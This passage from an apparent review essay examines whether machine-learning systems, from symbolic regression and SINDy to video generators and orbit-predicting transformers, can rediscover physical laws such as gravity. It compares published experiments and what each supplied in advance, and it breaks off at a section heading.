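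Schmidt and Lipson's program took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores to find a law for the double pendulum, and reusing terms from the laws of simpler systems reduced this to 7 or 8 hours. The law it found depended on which motions the data included. They report that the program found conservation of angular momentum when given only fast, chaotic motion. That law is approximately true when gravity has little effect. When given only slow swings, the program found approximations that hold for small angles. It found the exact energy law only when the data included both kinds of motion.

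Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program found such laws "without any prior knowledge about physics". They explained that the choice of variables influences the kind of law it finds. Given only positions, it found that the pendulum moves on a circle. With velocities as well, it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found equations of motion. Each search ended with a list of about ten equations, from which the researchers selected one by hand.

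Hillar and Sommer (2012) argue in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* that the claim about prior knowledge is false. They first published their objection in 2009 as *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*. *Science*, which published the original study, rejected their technical comment.

Their first point is mathematical. For systems with more than two variables, the published scoring rule compares the measured ratio dx/dy with

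(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy)/(∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx)

Factoring dx/dy out of the numerator leaves the denominator, so the whole expression equals dx/dy for any f, and every formula gets a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer conclude that Schmidt and Lipson must have used a different rule in practice.

They then reconstruct a rule that could have worked. Let x be a position and y its velocity. One version of the rule favours formulas for which

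(dy/dt)(∂f/∂y) + y(∂f/∂x) = 0

Hillar and Sommer point out that this follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives a rule that amounts to Newton's second law for simple systems. They argue that the program found laws of mechanics because its scoring rule already contained them.

The proof about the published rule is correct, but the objection that the rule builds in physics is stronger in some cases than in others. For a single pendulum, the equation with the plus sign only requires f to stay constant over time, because y is the rate at which x changes. This is the definition of a conserved quantity and doesn't assume gravity or any other particular force. For several moving parts, the rule makes a much more specific assumption, that a balance holds within a single pair of variables, and the version with the minus sign assumes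 even more. In every case, the program also benefited from having angles, velocities and trigonometric functions.

*An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) describes an algorithm that searches for a system's Lagrangian, a formula related to energy from which the equations of motion follow. The algorithm found a correct formula for the pendulum only after its designers biased the search, and it often took many hours. With the computers available, it found no formula for the double pendulum.

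### Ten balls and a bridge

*Discovery of Physics from Data* (de Silva, Higdon and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment closest to the falling apple. In June 2013, experimenters dropped 11 balls twice each from a bridge in Vancouver, about 35 metres above the landing site, and filmed the drops with a handheld iPad at 15 frames a second. They excluded the bowling ball because its measurements were corrupted. The remaining ten included a golf ball, two basketballs and four whiffle balls (light plastic balls with holes). Each drop gave about 49 height measurements.

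The camera shook, its resolution was low, the wind could affect a drop, and the rangefinder measured the bridge's height only to within half a metre. The experimenters chose not to run a cleaner experiment, because someone who knew nothing about falling objects wouldn't know which effects to remove.

The researchers required an equation for acceleration and gave SINDy a library of height x, velocity v and their products up to third powers. When SINDy analysed each ball separately, most of the equations included a false dependence on height. Two contained only a constant acceleration, with no term for air resistance.

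They then added a constraint called group sparsity, which requires every ball's equation to have the same terms but lets the coefficients differ. The program fits all the balls, removes terms that matter little across the group, and fits them again. This time it kept only a constant and a term in v, so each equation had the form of gravity plus air resistance.

| Ball | First drop | Second drop |
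|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | −9.34 + 0.05v | −9.44 − 0.03v |
| Baseball | −8.51 + 0.14v | −7.56 + 0.14v |
| Blue basketball | −6.71 + 0.15v | −7.50 + 0.07v |
| Whiffle ball 2 | −9.81 − 0.56v | −9.79 − 0.48v |

Height increases upwards, so v is negative during a fall, and a negative coefficient of v means that the air slows the ball. The basketballs and the baseball had positive coefficients on both drops, which makes no physical sense because it would mean that the air sped them up.

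The constants should all be −9.8, but across the 20 drops they ranged from −6.71 to −9.81. Their average was −8.5, and 19 of the 20 were too weak, so dropping more balls in the same way would probably not have fixed the estimate. De Silva and colleagues conclude that, from the data alone, gravity would seem slightly different for each ball. The experiment measured g far less accurately than the earlier calculation for an ideal webcam would suggest, because the calculation left out camera movement, air and other sources of error.

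The form of the air resistance was also wrong. For most of each fall, theory predicts a force roughly proportional to v², not v. In simulations with linear drag, the group method found the right terms even with random height errors of half a metre. But when the researchers added a small v² term, the method missed it even without noise. Lowering the cutoff enough to include v² also let in false terms. The researchers suggest changing the experiment to make the effect larger, for example by using a denser fluid or a large, light ball.

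These mistakes were hard to detect from short-term predictions. The researchers fitted equations to one drop and used them to predict the ball's height 2.8 seconds into the other. Adding linear drag to constant acceleration reduced the error considerably, but adding a v² term barely reduced it further. The equations' predictions diverged clearly only when the researchers extended them to 15 seconds. An overfitted equation for the golf ball matched the original fall well, but after about seven seconds its predicted speed grew towards infinity.

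### Newton's gravity from thirty years of orbits

Planets move with almost no air resistance, and astronomers have tracked them for centuries. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used the positions of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The training data covered 30 years in about 526,000 half-hour steps. In 30 years, Saturn completes roughly one orbit and Neptune less than a fifth of one.

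They began with a neural network whose structure came partly from mechanics. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network calculates a force from the displacement between the two. The force on one body is equal and opposite to the force on the other, which is Newton's third law. The program adds up the forces on each body and divides by an adjustable number:

acceleration of body i = (sum of forces on i)/mᵢ

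This is Newton's second law, so mᵢ serves as the body's mass. Training adjusted the force function and the masses until the calculated accelerations matched the data. The only mass supplied to the program was the Sun's, which was fixed at 1 to set the scale.

The researchers then took 500 examples of the force that the network had learned and used PySR, the symbolic-regression program mentioned earlier, to find a formula for them. It tested more than a hundred million expressions. The one with the best balance of simplicity and accuracy was

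**F** = −GM₁M₂**r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r is its length. This is Newton's inverse-square law, since the length of **r**/r³ is 1/r². The program also found a value of G close to the true one.

The network's learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. Replacing its force function with the formula and refitting the masses reduced the average error to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted after several months. With the refitted masses, the formula did as well as Newton's law with the correct masses.

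The remaining errors in mass were largest for Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and for small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid, which barely affect their neighbours. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, because a heavier body feels a stronger pull but is harder to move, so its mass shows only in its effect on other bodies.

Lemos and colleagues say they had to give the program Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that the force doesn't depend on where the pair is or which way it faces. They enforced independence from position by using only relative positions, and encouraged independence from orientation by rotating the whole solar system at random during training. They also expressed distances on a logarithmic scale and gave PySR the distance r as a ready-made variable. AI Feynman needed far more data when it had to find that variable itself.

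The data also already reflected the law of gravity. The positions came from HORIZONS, a service of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). JPL calculates them using equations of motion that include gravity, adjusted to fit telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. The resulting trajectories are accurate, but far smoother and more complete than the underlying observations. The test therefore shows that the method can extract the law of gravity from such trajectories, which is easier than extracting it from scattered observations like Tycho Brahe's.

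The same data contained traces of general relativity. Over 30 years, Mercury's orbit turns about 13 arcseconds more than Newton's theory predicts. But relativity changes Mercury's acceleration by only about one part in ten million, and the network's typical error was around 4%, so the program could not have detected the effect.

A more flexible model can fit such small effects without explaining them. *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides* (2021) reports a model, also trained on JPL data, that learned how the pull between bodies varies with distance. It predicted trajectories better than both Newton's theory and a standard approximation to general relativity. Its orbits for Mercury, Mars and the Moon also precessed at rates closer to the observed ones than Newton's did. However, a flexible curve can fit both the effects of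 relativity and the pull of bodies left out of the model, so the better fit is weak evidence for a better law.

### Recent work and a comparison

Newer methods mostly try to relax the requirements for clean data and well-chosen variables. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) combines SINDy with an autoencoder, a network that compresses many measurements into a few variables. The review *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that fit a smooth function to scattered measurements and then differentiate that function instead of the noisy data. Other methods use genetic algorithms to add terms to the library during the search.

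Lou and colleagues report that researchers have used equation discovery in space physics, geoscience, biology and the study of turbulence. They consider the problem often manageable when a law consists of a few standard terms with constant coefficients. It becomes much harder when the terms can take any form or the coefficients vary in space and time, and almost nobody has studied cases with both difficulties. They also stress that short, noisy or incomplete records may not be enough to identify a single equation, and that better algorithms alone won't remove this limit.

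The table compares the main cases by level of recovery. None of them included a test of the recovered law on a different kind of system. Lemos and colleagues argue that their formula would also work for galaxies, but they tested it on later years of the same solar system.

| Case | Data | Supplied in advance | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunton and colleagues, Lorenz system | About 100,000 simulated samples, with noise added to the rates | All three variables and a library containing the right terms | Equation in given variables |
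| Fasel and colleagues, hares and lynx | 21 yearly pelt counts per species | Both variables and a library | Plausible equation in given variables; true law unknown |
| *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, gravity | Trajectories from different starting distances | Starting distances | The right number of variables, but as mixtures of distance and velocity |
| Schmidt and Lipson, double pendulum | 1,520 tracked points | Angles, velocities, sine and cosine, a test for conserved quantities, and a final choice by hand | Equation in given variables |
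| de Silva and colleagues, falling balls | 20 drops with about 49 heights each | An equation for acceleration, a library, and the same terms for every ball | Fair short-term prediction; equation only roughly right |
| Lemos and colleagues, solar system | 30 years of positions for 31 bodies | Newton's second and third laws, symmetries, and distance as a variable | Equation in given variables, plus the values of the hidden masses |

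## Learning physics from video

In the trajectory experiments, researchers had already reduced the scene to numbers such as angles and heights. A learner that receives only video has to identify the objects and variables before it can look for a law. The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) calls this the main problem in equation discovery.

One 128 × 128 colour frame from a video of a pendulum contains 49,152 numbers, but the pendulum's state is fully described by just two, its angle and angular velocity. The learner has to discard nearly everything in each frame, and it needs a second frame to find the velocity.

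### Coordinates in which motion is simple

Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *Symbolic Pregression*, tried to add this missing step to AI Feynman, their formula-finding program. They made synthetic videos of a rocket moving in front of a fixed background under five laws. For each law, they generated 3,000 to 5,000 frames, divided into 100 to 150 trajectories of about 30 frames each, and shrank every frame to 64 × 64 pixels.

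The method trains three neural networks together. An encoder compresses each frame into a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the frame from them. The third network predicts the next frame's numbers from those of the previous two frames. If all three work well, the numbers must contain the rocket's position.

However, they may contain it in a very inconvenient form. A rocket moving at constant velocity obeys x₃ = 2x₂ − x₁, where the x's are its positions in three successive frames. An encoder could output z = x³ instead, and the third network could then use

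z₃ = (2∛z₂ − ∛z₁)³

Both versions predict the film equally well. Udrescu and Tegmark found that the networks learned complicated versions by default, because these far outnumber simple ones, so they added a penalty for nonlinear prediction rules. The penalty is zero for x's rule but not for z's, so training favours x.

An encoder with only two output numbers also tended to map the rocket's positions onto a folded sheet. Training could not unfold the sheet, because it would have had to map different images to the same point along the way. Udrescu and Tegmark gave the encoder five output numbers, which left room to unfold the sheet, and then kept the two directions that accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

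Finally, they estimated velocities and accelerations in the new coordinates and ran AI Feynman on them. In the table, one prime means a velocity and two primes mean an acceleration.

| Motion | Law recovered |
|---|---|
| No force | x″ = 0, y″ = 0 |
| Uniform gravity | x″ = −1, y″ = −1 |
| Magnetic field | x″ = y′/3, y″ = −x′/3 |
| Spring-like pull | x″ = −4x/9, y″ = −y/9 |
| Pull that grows as distance cubed | x″ = −kx(x² + y²), y″ = −ky(x² + y²), with k = 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

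Apart from a small error in k, these are the laws that generated the films, written in different units. The recovered gravity is 1 rather than the original 5 because uniformly stretched coordinates describe the film just as well. Udrescu and Tegmark chose the scale, along with the position and direction of the axes, to make the five sets of equations as short as possible overall.

The method also found undistorted coordinates when every frame was warped as if seen through a strange lens. It ignored up to ten smaller rockets scattered at random over each frame.

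This is the third level of recovery, in which the learner finds the variables as well as the equation, but the conditions were easy. Only one object moved, its appearance never changed, and the learner had thousands of frames. The penalty also suited the physics, since four of the five laws are linear and incur no penalty. For the fifth, Udrescu and Tegmark trained 14 networks with penalties of different strengths to see how far they could simplify the rule before it became less accurate.

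### Counting the variables

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to determine how many variables a system has before identifying them. They used videos of nine systems, ranging from a single pendulum to a lava lamp and a fire.

Their first network receives two consecutive frames, compresses them (in one version to 64 numbers), and predicts the next two frames. Each pair of frames becomes a point in a 64-dimensional space. If only one variable changes, the points lie along a curve, and doubling the distance from any point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. With two variables, the points lie on a surface and the number roughly quadruples. With d variables, it grows by a factor of about 2ᵈ, so counting neighbours at different distances gives an estimate of d. A second network then compresses the 64 numbers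 into exactly d.

After rounding, the method found the correct number of variables for three systems: two for the pendulum, four for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. The unrounded answer for a double pendulum was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number, four, rather than to five, because positions and velocities come in pairs. That rule relies on some knowledge of physics, so their claim to use no prior knowledge of the underlying physics is slightly too strong. The method also found eight variables each for a lava lamp and an "air dancer" (an inflatable figure that waves outside car lots), and 24 for the fire, but nobody knows the correct numbers for these.

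The variables were much harder to understand. Two of the four variables found for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of its arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but nothing fitted well. Columbia Engineering reports that each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different.

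As with the mixtures of distance and velocity described earlier, the reason is probably that Chen and colleagues trained their networks for accuracy, not for simple variables. The four variables still contained much of the information about the double pendulum's angles. A small extra network, trained on labels for 30% of the data, could convert the variables back into angles with errors of about 10 degrees.

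The compact variables also made long forecasts more stable. To forecast the motion of the double pendulums, the program repeatedly fed its own predictions back in as input. The frames soon became blurred or empty when it represented each input with 64 or 8,192 numbers. With four or six numbers, it kept producing recognisable pendulums, although it predicted the next frame less accurately.

Chen and colleagues could predict the motion and found a set of variables, but no equation. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) looks for variables that change smoothly, which makes them easier to use in equations, and *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) looks for ones that people can interpret. *Pixel2Phys* (2026) searches for the variables and a symbolic law at the same time. But according to King, getting a machine to invent concepts that its designers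 did not specify is still an unresolved challenge.

### Intuitive physics in V-JEPA

Larger video models usually produce no explicit variables, so researchers use their predictions to test what they have learned about physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) studies V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA predicts an internal summary of the hidden part instead of its pixels, so it can leave out details that are hard to predict.

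The test comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. A model receives two clips that are identical except that one violates physics, for example by showing a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA summarises the frames so far and predicts the summary of the frames to come. Its "surprise" is the distance between the predicted and actual summaries. It passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

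V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. A model that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models are now old, and their task was different because they had to say in words which clip was impossible. Garrido and colleagues also gave each model the number of past frames that worked best for each type of violation, so the scores are closer to the best possible performance than to typical performance.

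V-JEPA needed surprisingly little video. Garrido and colleagues retrained it on random fractions of a collection of tutorial videos that runs 15 years in total. With 0.1% of the collection, or 128 hours, it still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property they considered. However, training always processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through the 128 hours about 2,000 times. The kind of video also mattered, since training only on short clips of people handling objects gave scores close to chance.

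Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn such expectations without the built-in knowledge of objects that some psychologists believe infants have. The evidence is good for objects that vanish, jump or change shape. V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks on solidity or collisions. On gravity, it significantly outperformed them on one benchmark but not on another.

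This test is a coarse form of the first level, predicting the next observation. To choose the impossible clip, a model must have some expectation about what happens next, but it doesn't have to estimate a quantity such as the acceleration of a falling object. It could therefore pass without coming close to learning that an object dropped from rest falls ½gt² in time t.

### Generators outside their training range

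A video generator shows objects at particular positions, so researchers can measure its errors in numbers. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained generators from scratch on simulated films of coloured balls. The simplest films showed one ball moving at constant velocity, and others showed two balls colliding or a ball falling under gravity. The generator received the first three frames, which are enough to determine the motion, and had to produce the rest of a 32-frame film.

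Kang and colleagues first tested their video generators on new films with object speeds and sizes from the training range. For objects moving at constant velocity, the largest generator in the main comparison, trained on 3 million films, had an average velocity error of 0.012, only slightly above the 0.010 error from measuring velocity in the true films. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times larger. Larger models and 100 times more data did not reliably reduce this error.

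The law in these films is that the ball keeps its velocity, and three frames show what that velocity is. The failure therefore came from the generator's inductive bias, which favoured copying similar examples over finding a general rule. Kang and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They trained a generator on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4). When they showed it a ball of intermediate speed, the ball tended to slow down or speed up to resemble one of the two groups. As they narrowed the gap in the training speeds, the errors mostly disappeared.
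- They trained another generator on fast balls moving in both directions. When they showed it a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn round and move left.
- They trained a third on red balls and blue squares. When they showed it a red square, it turned the square into a ball, and in 1,400 tests of this kind they found no exceptions.

The generators did much better at combining familiar parts. In a more complicated simulation, each video contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. When tested on new combinations, the generator produced physically implausible videos 67% of the time after training on six combinations, and 10% of the time after training on 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so more data may explain part of the improvement.

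These results are out of date as a measure of what video models can do. The generators had at most 456 million parameters and learned from simple simulations. But the results are still good evidence that a model can predict almost perfectly within its training range, the first level, and still fail at the fourth, even for a law as simple as constant velocity.

### Dropped objects

In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to the falling apple example. They filmed 361 drops of everyday objects in places such as offices, kitchens and parks. They gave a video generator one image of an object at rest in mid-air, and it had to produce the fall.

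They first tested eight existing generators, including Sora and Runway Gen 3. In many of the videos the object stayed in the air, and in some it moved up. The generators that accepted text also received a caption saying that the object falls, but many still failed. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that such captions make success hard to interpret, because a model might make an apple fall only because the text says so.

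Li and colleagues then trained one of the eight, Open-Sora, on simulated drops. Its average error in the object's position on the real videos fell from 0.175 to 0.076, while the best of the other seven had an error of 0.138. About 5,000 two-second clips, less than three hours of video, were enough, and more did not help. But like V-JEPA, Open-Sora had already learned from a large video collection, and a version whose generating network started from random values did much worse on the same clips.

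The improvement was weaker outside the training range. The training objects fell from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, 1 to 3 metres from the camera. When Li and colleagues tested greater heights and distances, the average error in the time of impact rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. For comparison, a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds.

A subtler test used the ambiguity of a single image. A small object near the camera can look exactly like a larger one that is farther away and higher up, and the higher object takes longer to fall. If y is the object's height in the image, Y its real starting height relative to the camera, Z its distance and f the camera's focal length, then after time t

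y = (f/Z)(Y − ½gt²)

The first image fixes only the ratio of the object's height to its distance from the camera (Y/Z). A model that had learned both gravity and perspective would therefore produce a range of fall times, with the right probability for each. Li and colleagues made a new training set with a wide range of such cases and calculated the correct probabilities from the two laws. They then generated 128 videos from each of 50 images, and the distribution of fall times was wrong for all 50.

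Individual films were much better, because each one generally matched a correct fall from some possible height and distance. The model produced realistic motion but did not fully recover the law. It misjudged how likely the different falls were, and it was less accurate at unfamiliar heights and distances.

### Physics-IQ and its successors

Physics-IQ tests a wider range of physics. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes its 66 filmed scenarios, which involve solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. Many are unusual, so that a model cannot easily copy a familiar sequence. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so only those before it should fall.

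The researchers filmed each scenario twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. Depending on its design, a model received either a single frame or up to the first three seconds, and had to generate the last five seconds. The score combines how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much movement occurs, and in its pixels. Two films of the same scenario differ slightly, so the researchers set 100 as the score a real film gets when compared with its repeat.

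The best model, VideoPoet, had a physics score of 29.5 when given several frames and 20.3 when given only one. Sora scored 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to chance. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics score across the eight models tested. Eight is a small sample, but Sora's results show that a model can produce realistic videos and still score poorly on physics. In one Runway Gen 3 video, every frame looks realistic, but when a burning match touches water, a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

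A model can score low for reasons other than bad physics. Sora often cut between camera views, and the scoring heavily penalises any change of view. Motamed and colleagues expected Sora's score to improve substantially if a later version kept the camera still. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified*, with two of the benchmark's original creators taking part. They found shortcomings and proposed three changes to how it measures physical understanding.

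Published scores on the original single-frame test have risen only modestly. The best single-frame model in the original study scored 22.8. In April 2026, the highest score in *Physical Reasoning on Physics-IQ Single Frame*, a table on the benchmark-tracking website Wizwand, was 29.59. The table may omit higher scores published elsewhere.

Newer benchmarks are designed to locate the errors more precisely. *Apple-π* uses 400 videos covering ten tasks in classical mechanics, and separately tests perception, the formulation of a law, and deduction from that law. It also separates tasks that involve one law from those that combine several. *Apple-π* tested 11 models and concluded that current video models are still far from reliable simulators based on physical laws.

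*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 3,300 examples to test whether models that take in video and respond in text could give correct numerical answers. The answers often sounded plausible but had the wrong numbers, and the models relied more on remembered facts than on the video. A model could give a falling apple's acceleration as 9.8 metres per second squared from memory, so a better test would use a video in which gravity has a different strength.

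Developers can also train a video generator directly on physical laws. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, measure the motion in generated videos and reward motion that obeys Newton's laws. This is a sensible way to make better videos, but because the developers supplied the laws, the generator's accuracy would not be evidence that it could have learned them from video alone.

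The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current generators reproduce regularities such as falling objects and flowing liquids but do not strictly obey physical laws. It leaves open whether watching video can ever be enough, or whether a system must also act on the world. Acting could help with Kang and colleagues' coloured shapes, for example. If every red object in the videos is a ball and every blue one is a square, a system can't tell from watching alone whether colour and shape are related, but it could find out immediately if it were able to paint a square red.

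## Whether networks that predict orbits learn gravitation

Planetary orbits are a cleaner test than video of whether good prediction leads to a law, because physicists already know the law and a simulator can produce as many noiseless orbits as a researcher wants. Vafa and colleagues used such orbits to test whether a network trained only to predict where planets go next, as Kepler could, would also learn Newton's law of gravitation.

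### Ten million solar systems

Each simulated system had one star and up to ten planets, which did not pull on each other. A sequence listed the x and y coordinates of each body in turn, 1,000 positions in all, at intervals of either a week or six months. Ten million such sequences contain 20 billion tokens, the units that a transformer reads and predicts. Each token stood for one of 7,000 bins along an axis 100 astronomical units (AU) long. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide.

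The transformer had 109 million parameters. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position, and 100 steps ahead it was roughly 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

Many internal methods could produce predictions this good. Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to find out which kind the network used. The probe tests how a trained network generalises from a little new data.

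In Newton's mechanics, six numbers describe the state of a planet and its star: two for relative position, two for relative velocity and two for the masses. The researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the label was a different weighted sum of the six numbers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, meaning that they trained it further on those examples, and applied all 100 copies to the same new orbits. For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, they calculated

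S(i, j) = −average of [m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ)]²

where m(x) is a copy's prediction for x and the average runs over the copies. They did the same for an oracle, a simple model that receives the six numbers directly. A hundred examples leave many extrapolations open, so the probe does not mark any single prediction right or wrong. It checks whether the network gives similar answers for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle does.

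The network mostly did not learn gravitation. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead retain little more than they need to predict the next step. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

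The Othello results also show that a network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. Training on moves raised a transformer's accuracy at a new task, judging which colour had more pieces on the board, from 75% to 96%. Yet that transformer scored no better on the probe than one without the training.

### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the network had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on a planet, using about 10,000 systems, and then drew five random samples of 1,000 predictions each. For each sample, they used PySR to search for a formula for the force in terms of the two masses and the distance r.

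| Sample | Formula from the network's predictions | Formula from the oracle's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45]/(1/r + m₂) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the network's five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and PySR always returns some formula, so a simpler interpretation is that the five formulas are poor fits to one irregular function. Under either interpretation, the network had not learned an inverse-square law that it could apply to this task.

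The comparison with the oracle is not quite fair. The oracle was a crude method that averaged the two most similar training examples, but it was given the masses. The network had to infer them from the motion, which is hard because a small planet's mass barely affects its orbit. The researchers partly compensated for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data.

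Two further tests suggest that the missing masses were not the main problem. In one, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass, and had the network predict the force's direction as well as its strength. Its predictions for the planets of our solar system were still poor. In the other, they trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

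In a small version of the experiment, three language models, including OpenAI's o3, each received an orbit of 450 positions and ten force values without being told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, but those models are now old.

### Three changes to the design

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to choices in the network's design and proposed three remedies. The first concerns the bins. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random. At first, then, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data that they are close.

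The original network's embeddings captured the bins' positions only roughly. The best weighted sum of the embedding numbers matched a bin's true position with an R² of about 0.86. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit using these sums, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately without accurate positions. However, the original network predicted positions almost perfectly, so later layers may have recovered much of what this simple measure missed.

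Using fewer bins helps. In experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33/D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins thus takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But bins that are too wide make predictions coarse. With 128 bins, each would cover 0.78 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Venus.

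The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This removes the need to learn a map but lets small errors accumulate, because the network generates an orbit by feeding its own predictions back in. In the simulations, these errors often sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity.

The second remedy is to add random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the correct next position as the target. The network then learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when the training set was large, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

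These two changes produced accurate orbits, but the network's internal values still matched ellipses better than forces until Liu and colleagues applied the third remedy, the two-position window.

### Why the window matters

The equation of motion for a planet at position **r** relative to its star is

d²**r**/dt² = −GM**r**/|**r**|³

where M is the star's mass. It is a second-order equation, meaning that it contains a second derivative but no higher one. Over a short time step Δt it becomes

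**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM(Δt)² **r**(t)/|**r**(t)|³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The last term is the force per unit of the planet's mass, multiplied by (Δt)², and it bends the path towards the star. A network that receives only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to this last term.

A network with a hundred positions has another option. Kepler's ellipse can also be written as

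|**r**| = p − Ax − By

where p, A and B are constant along the orbit. Three well-separated positions determine all three constants, and the rest help average out errors. The network can then continue the curve without calculating a force.

This method is also less affected by noise. Liu and colleagues used units in which a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed 1, with a time step of 0.2. If each coordinate is off by 0.1, a velocity calculated from two successive positions is off by about 0.7 in each direction. An ellipse fitted to a hundred positions is far less sensitive to such errors.

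To see which method a network used, Liu and colleagues looked for weighted sums of its internal values that matched either the force or the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Both networks contain some information about both descriptions, but the precision differs. An R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about 32% of the quantity's standard deviation, while an R² of 0.999 leaves about 3%.

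Other models have picked up geometric regularities. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a model trained on simulated positions and velocities. Its internal frequencies vary with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. Liu (2026), in *Physics 2*, describes a transformer trained on circular motion. Over long forecasts, the predicted object kept roughly the right radius but began to jump around the circle.

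### Whether the remedies supply physics

Liu and colleagues argue that such biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". That is fair for the first two remedies, since many processes are smooth in space and training with noise would help almost any network that takes its own predictions as input.

The two-position window is a much more specific choice. Liu and colleagues chose it because Newton's equation is second-order, so they supplied the order of the equation and left the network to find the force. Lemos and colleagues supplied more by building Newton's second and third laws into their network.

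The longer window predicted more accurately, so someone who didn't know Newton's mechanics and chose the window by prediction error would have ended up with the ellipse. Choosing the force would take another criterion, such as success on a new kind of system.

The two-position window also depends on every star in Liu and colleagues' simulations having the same mass, with GM equal to 1. In the original data, the star's mass ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's, and the network did not receive it. Two positions can't determine an unknown mass M, because they fit many values of M, each of which would give a different next position. A third position would determine the acceleration, and therefore M, just as three frames determine the apple's acceleration.

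Finding a force among a network's internal values isn't the same as stating a law. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires researchers to know what to look for. They also didn't run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so it is unclear whether the two-position network would use its force values on a new task.

### Reading the force without retraining

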